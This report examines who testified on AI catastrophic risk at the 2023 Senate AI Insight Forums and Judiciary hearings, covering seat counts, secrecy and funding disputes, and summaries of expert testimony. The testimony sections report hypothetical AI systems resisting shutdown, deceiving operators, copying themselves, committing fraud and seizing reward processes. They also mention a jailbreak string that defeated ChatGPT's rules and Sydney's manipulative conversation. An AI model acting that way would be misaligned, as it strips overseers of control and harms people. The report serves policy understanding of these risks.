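# Catastrophic-Risk Witnesses at the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums and Congressional Hearings

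## How Congress took advice on AI in 2023

In 2023 the United States Congress invited company executives, university researchers, union leaders, civil-rights lawyers and investors to Washington to advise it on what, if anything, to do about artificial intelligence (AI). A few told senators that advanced AI could cause mass death or even human extinction. Most sessions dealt with other matters, such as jobs, elections, copyright and competition with China.

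In 2023, congressional committees questioned witnesses about AI at public hearings. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, and three colleagues also hosted a new series of nine private discussions called the AI Insight Forums.

### The events of the year

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Federal policymakers spent much of the next year trying to understand the technology.

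- March 2023: researchers and technology executives published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, helped write it. The lead signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk. By December the letter had nearly 34,000 signatures, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running account of the forums on the news site Tech Policy Press.
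- May 16: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee and, as VentureBeat reported, agreed with calls for an agency to regulate AI.
- May 30: a nonprofit published a one-sentence warning about extinction, quoted below.
- June 21: Schumer announced the forums.
- July 25: the same Judiciary subcommittee heard Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.
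- September 13 to December 6: Schumer and his co-hosts held the nine forums, some of them two to a day.

The one-sentence statement of May 30 says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signers.

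The letter called for a specific action that would have burdened any laboratory about to train its next model. The sentence, which people often conflate with the letter, called for no particular action, and that may be why heads of leading laboratories were willing to sign it. A signature on the sentence is decent evidence that someone was willing to publicly treat extinction as a serious possibility, but it doesn't show what that person wanted Congress to do.

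### The terms of the debate

In this report, catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass casualties or worse, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. When he opened the eighth forum, Schumer (2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*) gave the example that someone might use an AI system to create a deadly new pathogen more easily. Extinction risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves humanity dying out, so a witness could warn of an engineered plague that kills a million people without warning of extinction. Other witnesses were more worried about present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as hiring software marking down applicants of one race.

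Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. A chess program isn't AGI, however well it plays. A single system that could keep a company's accounts, design a drug and argue an appeal as well as the people who do those jobs would come much closer. The boundary is blurry, and the four forum hosts admitted as much. Writing in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, they noted that experts did not widely agree on a definition of AGI or on the threshold for reaching it. (So two guests at the same table could give very different odds of "AGI" partly because they had different machines in mind.)

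Alignment means making an AI system act as its designers and users intend. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give honest answers and trains it to earn high ratings from its users. If the chatbot learns to get those ratings by flattering them, it isn't doing what the company intended. Politicians tended to use the word more loosely, to mean that AI respects democratic values.

Under licensing, a developer needs government permission, which the government can withdraw, to build or release certain AI models. The best-known example from 2023 is a bill outline that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released on September 8. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses, to register with an independent oversight body, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *Leader Schumer Holds the Senate’s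 Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023).

### How a hearing works

Witnesses testify at Senate hearings by invitation, usually from the committee chair, who belongs to the majority party. Committee staff first look for candidates and often interview them. The minority party also has a say through the ranking member, its senior member on the committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), the two parties typically agree on the list informally. If they can't, a majority of the committee's minority-party members can call their own witnesses for at least one day of hearings, though they seldom invoke that rule formally. Committees generally seek a range of views, but they may invite witnesses who all hold the same view.

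A witness normally files written testimony at least a day ahead, often with no length limit, and then summarizes it aloud. Senators then take turns asking questions, commonly alternating between the parties. In several committees, each senator gets five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a chance. Senators can also send written questions afterwards. Committees rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but do so more often at investigative ones.

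A committee must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing online within 21 business days, and most committees later print the hearing. The printed version can include written testimony, answers to follow-up questions, and letters from people who never appeared. According to an older Congressional Research Service guide, *Hearings in the U.S. Senate*, if a committee likes a bill after a hearing, its members normally meet to amend it (a "markup") and then report it to the full Senate for a vote. Most bills do not reach that stage.

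### Schumer's objection to hearings

Schumer thought this process was wrong for AI, or at least not enough. He made the argument on June 21, 2023, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He complained that at a hearing each member asks questions five minutes at a time, on different issues, and predicted that by the time Congress acted that way AI would "have evolved into something new". He said Congress could draw on decades of earlier law on labor, health care or defense but was starting almost from scratch on AI, where even the experts weren't sure which questions lawmakers should be asking. He wanted those experts around one table, arguing with each other while senators listened. The Working Group later added another reason, that AI does not fall neatly within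 any one committee's jurisdiction.

The complaint about format is stronger than the complaint about speed. Five-minute turns make it hard to follow a technical disagreement to the end. But the forums added a stage to the process without removing one, since Schumer said the committees would remain the "key drivers" of AI policy and would keep holding hearings. When his host at the think tank asked about a timetable for legislation, he said it would take months (CSIS 2023). By September 12, the day before the first forum, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who co-hosted the forums, expected nothing to pass that year and hoped for the next, MeriTalk reported.

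The same speech introduced the SAFE Innovation Framework. It was a statement of priorities and had no legal force. Innovation came first; Schumer called it the "north star". The letters of SAFE stood for four conditions on it:

- Security covered foreign adversaries and rogue groups at home, and also the security of American workers' jobs.
- Accountability took in the exploitation of children and addicts, racial bias in hiring, and payment for writers and artists whose work AI companies use.
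- Foundations meant democratic ones, elections above all.
- Explainability was the ability to find out, in simple terms, why an AI system gave the answer it gave.

None of the four headings was about extinction, but Schumer did list "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the "real dangers" of AI. When he read out ten topics for the coming forums, "guarding against doomsday scenarios" was the seventh, between national security and AI's role in society. Because he put the subject on his agenda before the forums began, the doomsday forum can't be evidence that the guests persuaded him to hold it. Whoever persuaded him did so earlier, perhaps through the letter, the May statement or the hundred or so experts and advocates his office had consulted that spring.

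### How the forums worked

Two Democrats, Schumer and Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, hosted the forums. They invited the guests and moderated the discussion. Other senators and their staff could attend, but at the first forum they could not speak or ask questions. The hosts closed the forums to the press and the public and published no transcript. Senate rules require a committee to keep a transcript or recording even of a closed meeting, unless a majority of its members votes otherwise, but the four hosts were not a committee.

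Rounds defended holding the forums behind closed doors, saying guests might be more candid. Mike Capps, who runs the software company Howso and attended the seventh forum, told Lazzaro (*2023's most pleasant surprise*, 2023) that the senators' questions were strong and well informed, and that he thought the privacy helped keep the discussion focused. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who attended the second forum, told VentureBeat that people can speak more directly in private, but "there's no accountability for what's said".

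The forums gave each guest little time to speak. The first lasted six hours and the second three. By the fourth, the hosts were allotting two hours for sixteen guests. One of them, the racial-equity consultant Dominique Harrison, told Miller that she had wanted to return to discrimination in lending but never got the chance. By Miller's count, each forum had between 15 and 22 guests. The eighth, by then titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", had seventeen guests and two hours, the first for risks and the second for solutions. That allowed about seven minutes per guest if no senator spoke.

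Participants could make a fuller case in writing. The hosts asked those in the eighth forum for statements of up to five pages, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.

### What each kind of source can prove

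A hearing record shows who said what, in which words, and which senator had asked. It is harder to tell why a senator never raised extinction. The senator may have thought the idea absurd, or may have spent the five minutes on a more immediate concern.

Only fragmentary records of the forums exist. The written statements are the most solid, but they show what guests prepared, which may differ from what anyone heard. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) is dated November 29, a week before the forum. In it, he argues that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. He recalls that one of his main points at the forum was that the policy playbook of the last fifty years would not work for general AI systems. That point is compatible with his written argument but could not be inferred from it.

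The set of statements is also incomplete. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* has entries for fifteen of the seventeen guests. One of the two missing is Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO union federation, the only labor representative at that forum. The Working Group's list of participants links to no statements for the first forum, which had the most famous guests.

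Schumer, one of the hosts, told reporters in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum* that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI. He also referred to "doomsday scenarios that were mentioned in the room", so the subject came up on September 13, but he did not say who raised it or how anyone replied. Because he was trying to build support for legislation, he had good reason to emphasize agreement.

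The rest of what is known about the forums comes from guests who talked to reporters, and they are the only source for some of the most interesting facts. Miller reports that Schumer began the eighth forum by asking each guest for a p(doom), their personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Schumer's published opening statement does not include the question, but several guests discussed it with Miller on the record, so it is about as well supported as a fact from a closed meeting can be.

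Even the guest lists don't quite match. Miller lists 22 people for the first forum and the Working Group lists 31, apparently because it also counted colleagues who accompanied the principal guests. For the fourth forum, Miller lists Janelle Jones as the representative of the Service Employees International Union, while the Working Group lists Alvin Velazquez. Lazzaro wrote that the guests invited to the first forum were all powerful technology executives, but the lists published beforehand included the presidents of the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild.

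## Who was invited, and how many spoke for catastrophic risk

The hosts filled 165 seats across the nine AI Insight Forums. Five went to people who worked mainly on preventing an AI catastrophe. Also counting executives and campaigners who had warned of one raises the total to eleven. But at the best-known public hearings, held by the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee on May 16 and July 25, four of the six witnesses had given such warnings.

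### How many guests there were

The total depends on whether the first forum is counted by seats, for which Miller's 22 is the better count, or by people who attended, for which the Senate AI Working Group's 31 is better. Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported that all 22 principals were due to attend a morning session, and that at least a few of the technology executives would leave after lunch and send in deputies. The Working Group's nine extra names fit that account, since each came from an organization that already had a guest. Meta, for example, had Nick Clegg as well as Mark Zuckerberg, and Microsoft had Brad Smith as well as Satya Nadella. The Motion Picture Association and the civil-rights group UnidosUS, which are not technology companies, also brought second people. CDIA, a trade association for the consumer data industry, collected 22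 names from news accounts, all of which are among the Working Group's 31.

The nine forums had 165 seats if the first forum is counted as having 22, or 174 if it is counted as having 31. The official lists show that four people attended two forums each, although Miller wrote that only two speakers attended more than one. Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute, attended the second and eighth forums. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association attended the first and ninth. The 165-seat count therefore represents 161 people, which is consistent with the hosts' statement that more than 150 experts took part.

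### Counting the forum seats

Any sorting of these guests takes some judgment, so the rule matters. Each seat belongs to one group only:

- "Safety" means people whose work in 2023 centered on preventing AI catastrophe, whoever employed them, and staff of nonprofits concerned with such risks.
- "Others who warned" means Elon Musk, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, and everyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose chief executives had both warned of catastrophe in public.
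- Everyone else goes by the first job on the guest list. Investors, trade associations and consultancies count as industry. So do Bill Gates and Schmidt, who no longer ran companies but owed their prominence to having run them.
- "Civil society" takes in civil-rights groups, think tanks, professional associations and other nonprofits.

| Forum | Seats | Safety | Others who warned | Other industry | Labor | Civil society | Academics | Officials and others |
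|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | 22 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
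| 8. Risk and doomsday scenarios | 17 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 9. National security | 21 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All nine | 165 | 5 | 6 | 68 | 16 | 44 | 18 | 8 |

The five safety seats, 3 percent of the total, belonged to Max Tegmark at the second forum, Mackenzie Arnold at the sixth, and Malo Bourgon, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at the eighth. Arnold fits this category least well. The seat counts because Arnold's employer, the Legal Priorities Project, was a nonprofit that chose its legal research with long-run risks in mind. But the part of Arnold's written statement that Miller quotes is about Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Bengio and Russell were university professors, so sorting strictly by employer would give three safety seats and twenty academic ones.

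The wider rule adds Musk, Harris, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic at the first forum, then Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Madry of OpenAI at the eighth. Clark is easy to overlook. If Kaplan counts because he co-founded Anthropic, though, Clark has to count for the same reason, and the total is then eleven, or just under 7 percent. (Leave Clark out and it is ten.)

Other borderline choices barely change the result. Rocco Casagrande, who attended the eighth forum, ran a biosecurity consultancy and could reasonably be the twelfth name on the wider list, since catastrophic risk includes engineered plagues. Using the Working Group's 31 names for the first forum would add Harris's co-founder Aza Raskin, but also eight people who don't belong in either column. The wider list of eleven would need six more guests to reach even a tenth of the 165 seats.

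The eleven seats were also concentrated, with nine in the first and eighth forums. Of the 126 seats in the other seven forums, only Tegmark's and Arnold's fall in either column. The ninth forum, on national security, had nobody from either column, although a pathogen designed with an AI system's help is clearly a national security problem.

Industry is by far the largest group, with 68 seats, or 73 (44 percent of the total) if Musk and the four people from OpenAI and Anthropic are included. For the first six forums, the same sorting gives 44 industry seats out of 108, which matches Miller's tally. Someone else might move a dozen people between industry, civil society and the universities, but this would not change the two safety columns. Cathy O'Neil, for example, is a well-known critic of algorithms but counts as industry here because she runs an auditing firm.

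Some guests also got more speaking time than others. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of airtime, partly because the format was looser than a hearing's. At the ninth, Schumer put his first few questions to Schmidt. Without transcripts, nobody can check how much Tegmark spoke as one of 21 guests in a three-hour session about innovation. The eighth forum's subject favored the safety guests, so catastrophe probably took up a larger share of the conversation than their five of the seventeen seats would suggest.

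### The hearings

The Judiciary subcommittee used much smaller panels. On May 16 it heard from Altman, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of mainstream AI research. Only Altman fits the wider rule. Marcus is harder to classify because he had signed the March letter asking for a six-month pause. He told Senator Hawley that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that his concern was companies releasing systems to something like 100 million people with no outside review. It seems fairer to leave him out of the count, since that concern is about unreliable products used at enormous scale.

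On July 25 the subcommittee called only Dario Amodei, Bengio and Russell. All three fit the wider rule, and Bengio and Russell also fit the narrow one. The panel included no skeptics and no one from a union or civil-rights group. Across the two hearings, two of the six witnesses fit the narrow rule and four fit the wider one.

An assessment of the safety researchers' access should include the hearings as well as the forums. A hearing witness shared the afternoon with two other people, while a guest at the eighth forum shared two hours with sixteen others. The witnesses also spoke under oath, as is the Judiciary Committee's custom, and left a public transcript. But largely the same people spoke at both. Bengio and Russell attended the July hearing and the eighth forum, and Anthropic sent Amodei to the hearing and Kaplan to the forum.

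Other committees heard from people of a different kind, who worked at think tanks that Washington already consulted. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation for Politico, identified three:

- Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, recommended policies on long-term AI risk, including licensing, to the House Science Committee.
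- Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, testified about existential risks from AI, and biosecurity in particular, to a Senate Homeland Security subpanel in September.
- Dewey Murdick, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testified alongside Alstott on long-term risks.

These three hearings are a minimum. According to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the July 25 hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. In the week of the first forum, the Judiciary, Commerce and Homeland Security committees all held AI hearings of some kind.

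The three were not entirely separate voices. RAND and CSET both took large grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder that had long concentrated on threats to human survival. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity and supplied almost all of CSET's money. Matheny had also just joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic. RAND's spokesperson said that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations and that Matheny had no financial stake as a trustee. CSET's spokesperson said that the center chose its own research and conclusions. These ties do not show that any witness said something he did not believe, but the shared funder made RAND and CSET slightly less independent of each other as sources of alarm.

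### Groups that took part only on paper

The printed volume for the May 16 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists ten submissions from groups and people who did not testify. Senator Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, entered all ten. One is a May 15 memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organization. It takes up at most three pages, while a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses governments' AI policies, takes up more than 1,200.

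The other submissions came from engineering and computing societies, a technology trade group, the consumer group Public Knowledge, the AI company Stability AI and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. Blumenthal kept the record open for a week, and the engineers' letter is dated six days after the hearing. Three of the organizations later got a seat at a forum: the Future of Life Institute, Public Knowledge and Stability AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which did not get one, was among the critics of the closed format, VentureBeat reported.

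The record of the July 25 hearing, which had the most alarming panel, contains no submission from a safety group. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) lists only one additional document, a newspaper article that Hawley submitted about the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT took on human workers. Safety groups instead published their reactions on their own websites, where senators may well have read them. In *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2023) praised the choice of witnesses and asked Congress to regulate immediately. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) collected senators' and witnesses' remarks on global security risks.

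Alstott had approached Congress more privately. In April he told members of a network of policy groups that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, according to Bordelon, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document wasn't final.

The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the May statement on extinction, had no guest at any of the nine forums, and neither did the Center for AI Policy. Google sent people to three of the forums, but none came from Google DeepMind, whose head, Demis Hassabis, had signed the statement.

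### The dispute over balance and secrecy

Critics at the time mostly objected to the number of executives and to the closed-door format, and few asked for more safety researchers.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and member of Schumer's leadership team, was the most persistent critic. Two days before the first forum, she said that technology companies would be lobbying Congress "without anybody to push back against them", as Seddiq reported. She told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*) that if billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. After attending the first session, she called closed meetings for "tech giants" a terrible precedent, though a reporter later saw her going into the second. Hawley, a Republican, similarly objected to treating advice from "the biggest monopolists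 in the world" as a breakthrough, Fortune (2023) reported.

Some guests were uncomfortable too. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, wrote before the first forum that the guest list might not be the most representative or inclusive. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy about the first forum's lack of balance, especially because it was probably the most visible. She said she was glad that later forums had included more diverse voices.

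The hosts disagreed that there was a problem. Heinrich said they remained committed to hearing a range of perspectives. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer called the attendees "a very balanced group" and said he wanted skeptics from labor and civil rights as well as from inside the industry. The Working Group later wrote that every forum was meant to include companies that build, supply and use AI, along with people from academia and civil society, such as researchers, union leaders and civil-rights leaders.

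Stoyanovich is closer to right. Companies, investors and trade associations held 14 of the 22 seats at the first forum, or 64 percent, and 41 percent of the seats at the eight that followed. Warren's phrase was too strong even for the first forum, on September 13, which included three union presidents and the heads of two civil-rights organizations, but a split of 14 to 8 was not balanced. The later forums were uneven too. Miller thought the ninth was perhaps the least balanced of all, with two civil-liberties groups and one union alongside many technology and defense companies.

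After the second forum, Justine Bateman, a writer and director who belongs to three Hollywood guilds, made the narrower point that only one of the 43 guests so far was an artist, Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. The seventh forum partly addressed this, with guests including the musician Rick Beato, the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and an official of IATSE, which represents film and stage crews.

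Unions as a whole did slightly better than Bateman's example suggests. Miller counted 13 union seats among the first 127. Ballantyne's seat at the second forum makes it 14, if the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute counts as a union, and the last two forums bring the total to 16 out of 165. Five of those seats were at the workforce forum, and none were at the elections forum. Labor still had more than three times as many seats as the safety specialists.

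Russell had the opposite complaint. He told Miller he was "a little surprised" that senators had invited people with a vested interest in denying extreme risk to a discussion about it. He would presumably have preferred a panel more like the one on July 25, where no one presented an opposing view. The eighth forum's mix of participants seems better suited to testing the warnings, provided someone kept a record of the exchange, but the hosts did not publish one.

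The best evidence for the hosts on secrecy comes from Mike Capps, the software executive who attended the seventh forum. He told Fortune (2023) that nobody was seeking a partisan television moment and that about 80 congressional staffers were taking notes. That benefited the people in the room, but it doesn't answer Warren, who complained on behalf of everyone who wasn't there.

### The fellows in Senate offices

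Guest lists would not show influence that worked through senators' staff. In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with AI safety, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Schumer's three co-hosts, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal had one who came directly from OpenAI, and photographs showed at least two fellows inside the first forum. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term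 AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that it had no active role in screening or placing them. According to an August 2022 document that Bordelon found, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Blumenthal's office said that he made his own decisions, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Nothing in the article shows that a fellow chose a guest. If the plan was to fill the forums with people worried about extinction, it had little success, since they held five of the 165 seats, but a fellow who helped to draft a licensing bill would have had influence that a seat count does not measure.

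## The case made by safety researchers and nonprofits

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Malo Bourgon, Max Tegmark and Mackenzie Arnold all filed written statements, and Russell and Bengio also gave sworn opening statements on July 25. All but Arnold argued that companies were trying to build machines more capable than people, that nobody knew how to control such machines, and that developers should have to solve the control problem before building them. Arnold wrote about who should pay when something goes wrong. None of the five told senators that the chatbots of 2023 could wipe out humanity.

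### Russell on control

Russell asked the subcommittee, "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, he reminded senators that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Russell said the world had ignored this warning, as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and received an out-of-office reply.

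*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) starts from AI researchers' definition of intelligence, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as checkmate or a destination, and the machine finds a way to reach it. But people may supply the wrong objective, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A machine with a badly specified objective could harm its owners in a similar way, and a more capable machine would do so more thoroughly. It might also work out that people were likely to interfere, which would give it a reason to stop them, acquire resources or deceive them. None of this requires malice or consciousness. Russell compared the outcome to losing at chess against a better program.

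Russell's main example of an objective already going wrong in the world was social media. He told the subcommittee under oath, as a fact, that companies trained their recommendation algorithms to maximize clicks and that the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users and polarizing societies. This was a plausible hypothesis, and he was more careful in writing, where he said that theoretical analysis and simulations "suggest" that the algorithms gradually change people's tastes to make them more predictable. Nobody outside the companies could test this at scale because the companies would not share their data. Russell said he had negotiated with one large platform for three years before it backed out.

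Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, worried Russell more because nobody had explicitly specified their goals. They learn to imitate human writing. But people write to win an argument, sell a product or persuade someone to marry them, and Russell thought a model might pick up such goals along with the words. He cited New York Times reporter Kevin Roose's conversation with "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney declared its love for Roose, urged him to leave his wife, and kept returning to the subject after he tried to talk about garden rakes.

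One strange conversation can't settle whether Sydney was pursuing a goal or continuing a kind of story common in its training data. Russell suggested that different conversations might activate different and even contradictory goals, so that one model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. This is a more modest claim than saying the model has a lasting plan. He was firmer that nobody could look inside a model and find out whether it was pursuing goals, and he did not think existing safety training made up for this. Continuing a comparison with nuclear reactors, he wrote that the current methods leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently.

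### Bengio's four factors

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for the deep learning methods behind these systems. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) distinguished what an AI system can do from what it is trying to do, and compared setting its goal to writing a contract. A client can't list every circumstance in advance, so a skilled contractor can satisfy the wording while defeating its purpose, even if the contractor knows what the client wanted. More skill makes the contractor better at finding loopholes without making the contractor want to close them.

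Bengio was most concerned about goals that give an AI system a reason to preserve itself. A system will do worse at almost any task if someone switches it off, so it may come to resist being switched off although nobody asked it to. Bengio acknowledged that this sounded like science fiction, but he asked senators to suppose that someone gave a superhuman AI an internet connection and a bank account. He argued that nobody could guarantee it couldn't copy itself onto other computers, earn money by fraud, or hire people who didn't know what they were working on. This is a decent reason for caution, but it doesn't do much to establish how likely these outcomes are, because it assumes the AI is already superhuman.

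For legislators, the most useful part of his testimony was a list of four conditions that together allow an AI system to do great harm:

- Access is about who may use or alter powerful systems, and under what duties. Governments let very few people fly passenger jets, for example.
- Alignment is whether the system does what its operators intend, in keeping with society's values.
- Raw intellectual power depends on the algorithms, the computing power and the data.
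- Scope of action is how much the system can affect. One that controls weapons can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

Bengio called these "choke points". Alignment was an unsolved research problem, but a government could restrict access to a system or keep it off the internet without waiting for a solution. He also saw that restricting access could concentrate power in a few large companies. To limit this, he wanted a substantial share of the organizations permitted to work on advanced models to have a duty to spread the benefits.

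By the eighth forum he had more to say about where harmful goals might come from. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave three routes:

- Someone might deliberately tell a powerful system to preserve itself above all else. Some researchers, he noted, had publicly said they would like AI to replace humanity.
- Developers might fail to build in the constraints they wanted. Researchers had already found a string of characters that made ChatGPT ignore its safety rules.
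- Training that rewards good behavior might teach a system to want the reward itself, and a capable enough system could then seize control of the process that hands out rewards.

He added that people might also lose control without any machine taking it, if organizations kept handing decisions to AI because it was cheaper and faster and their competitors were doing the same. Bengio conceded that no one can be fully confident about dangers that no laboratory has reproduced. But he said all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

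### Why Bourgon expected to lose control

Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the bleakest case. He argued that once people automate a mental task such as chess, machines soon surpass them at it for good. He saw no reason why scientific research, persuasion or "strategizing about how to gain power in the larger world" should be different. He concluded that a general system that reached human level would soon surpass it.

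He then asked what happens when a less intelligent party tries to control a more intelligent one, and pointed to humanity's effect on other species. People have driven many to extinction over the last 10,000 years without hating them, because human goals conflicted with theirs. He argued that avoiding the same fate would require making AI want what people want, which in turn requires understanding how AI works. Developers lacked that understanding because they grow these systems more than they build them, and when they look inside, they see trillions of numbers. MIRI had worked on alignment for over a decade and judged that humanity was nowhere near a solution.

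Bourgon concluded from this that if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the most likely outcome was human extinction. His premises support a serious possibility of losing control better than they support the claim that extinction was "most likely". Developers can train and test their systems, however crudely, whereas other species had no say in how evolution shaped human wants. Bourgon presumably thought crude training would not be enough, and he may have been right, but on that point he mostly gave MIRI's assessment without arguing for it. He wrote plainly that present-day systems posed no existential threat.

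### Tegmark on innovation, Arnold on liability

Tegmark spoke at the second forum, which was on innovation, the "north star" of Schumer's framework, and he made his case in terms of innovation. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), he divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, controllable general-purpose systems, and uncontrollable systems, often called superintelligence. He argued that the narrow and controllable kinds could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet imagined, with decades of growth still to come, but that the leading companies were aiming for the uncontrollable kind. On the day of the forum, he also complained that lawmakers were moving too slowly on the danger to human survival, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

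The classification is a good answer to anyone who thinks caution means giving up new medicines. But Tegmark defined superintelligence as something people can't control, while Russell and Bengio both treated control as an open research question.

Tegmark also argued that weak regulation can ruin an industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the United States authorized no new nuclear plants for more than thirty years. Engineers at the company that made the defective mechanism had spotted the flaw beforehand, but the company failed to warn its customers. Tegmark thought proper oversight would probably have prevented the accident. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed the reactor, so the example also shows that regulators can miss flaws when they issue a license.

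In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) of the Legal Priorities Project considered whether victims could recover damages if a criminal used an AI system to help make a biological weapon. They could sue the criminal, who probably couldn't pay. If they sued the developer instead, a judge might decide that the criminal's deliberate act broke the chain of causation. Arnold therefore proposed strict liability, under which a developer owes damages even if nobody proves carelessness. It would cover harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that copy themselves, alter themselves or pursue their own goals.

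Russell had made a similar point at the July hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, nobody would excuse the company just because its label advised against using more than three ounces in one place.

Arnold also warned that if Congress punished companies when thieves stole their models but left them free to publish the same models, some might publish to escape liability. The obvious weakness of liability is that nobody could sue after an extinction. Arnold partly allowed for this by proposing heavier duties in advance wherever a harm would be hard to contain or repair.

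### The argument they shared

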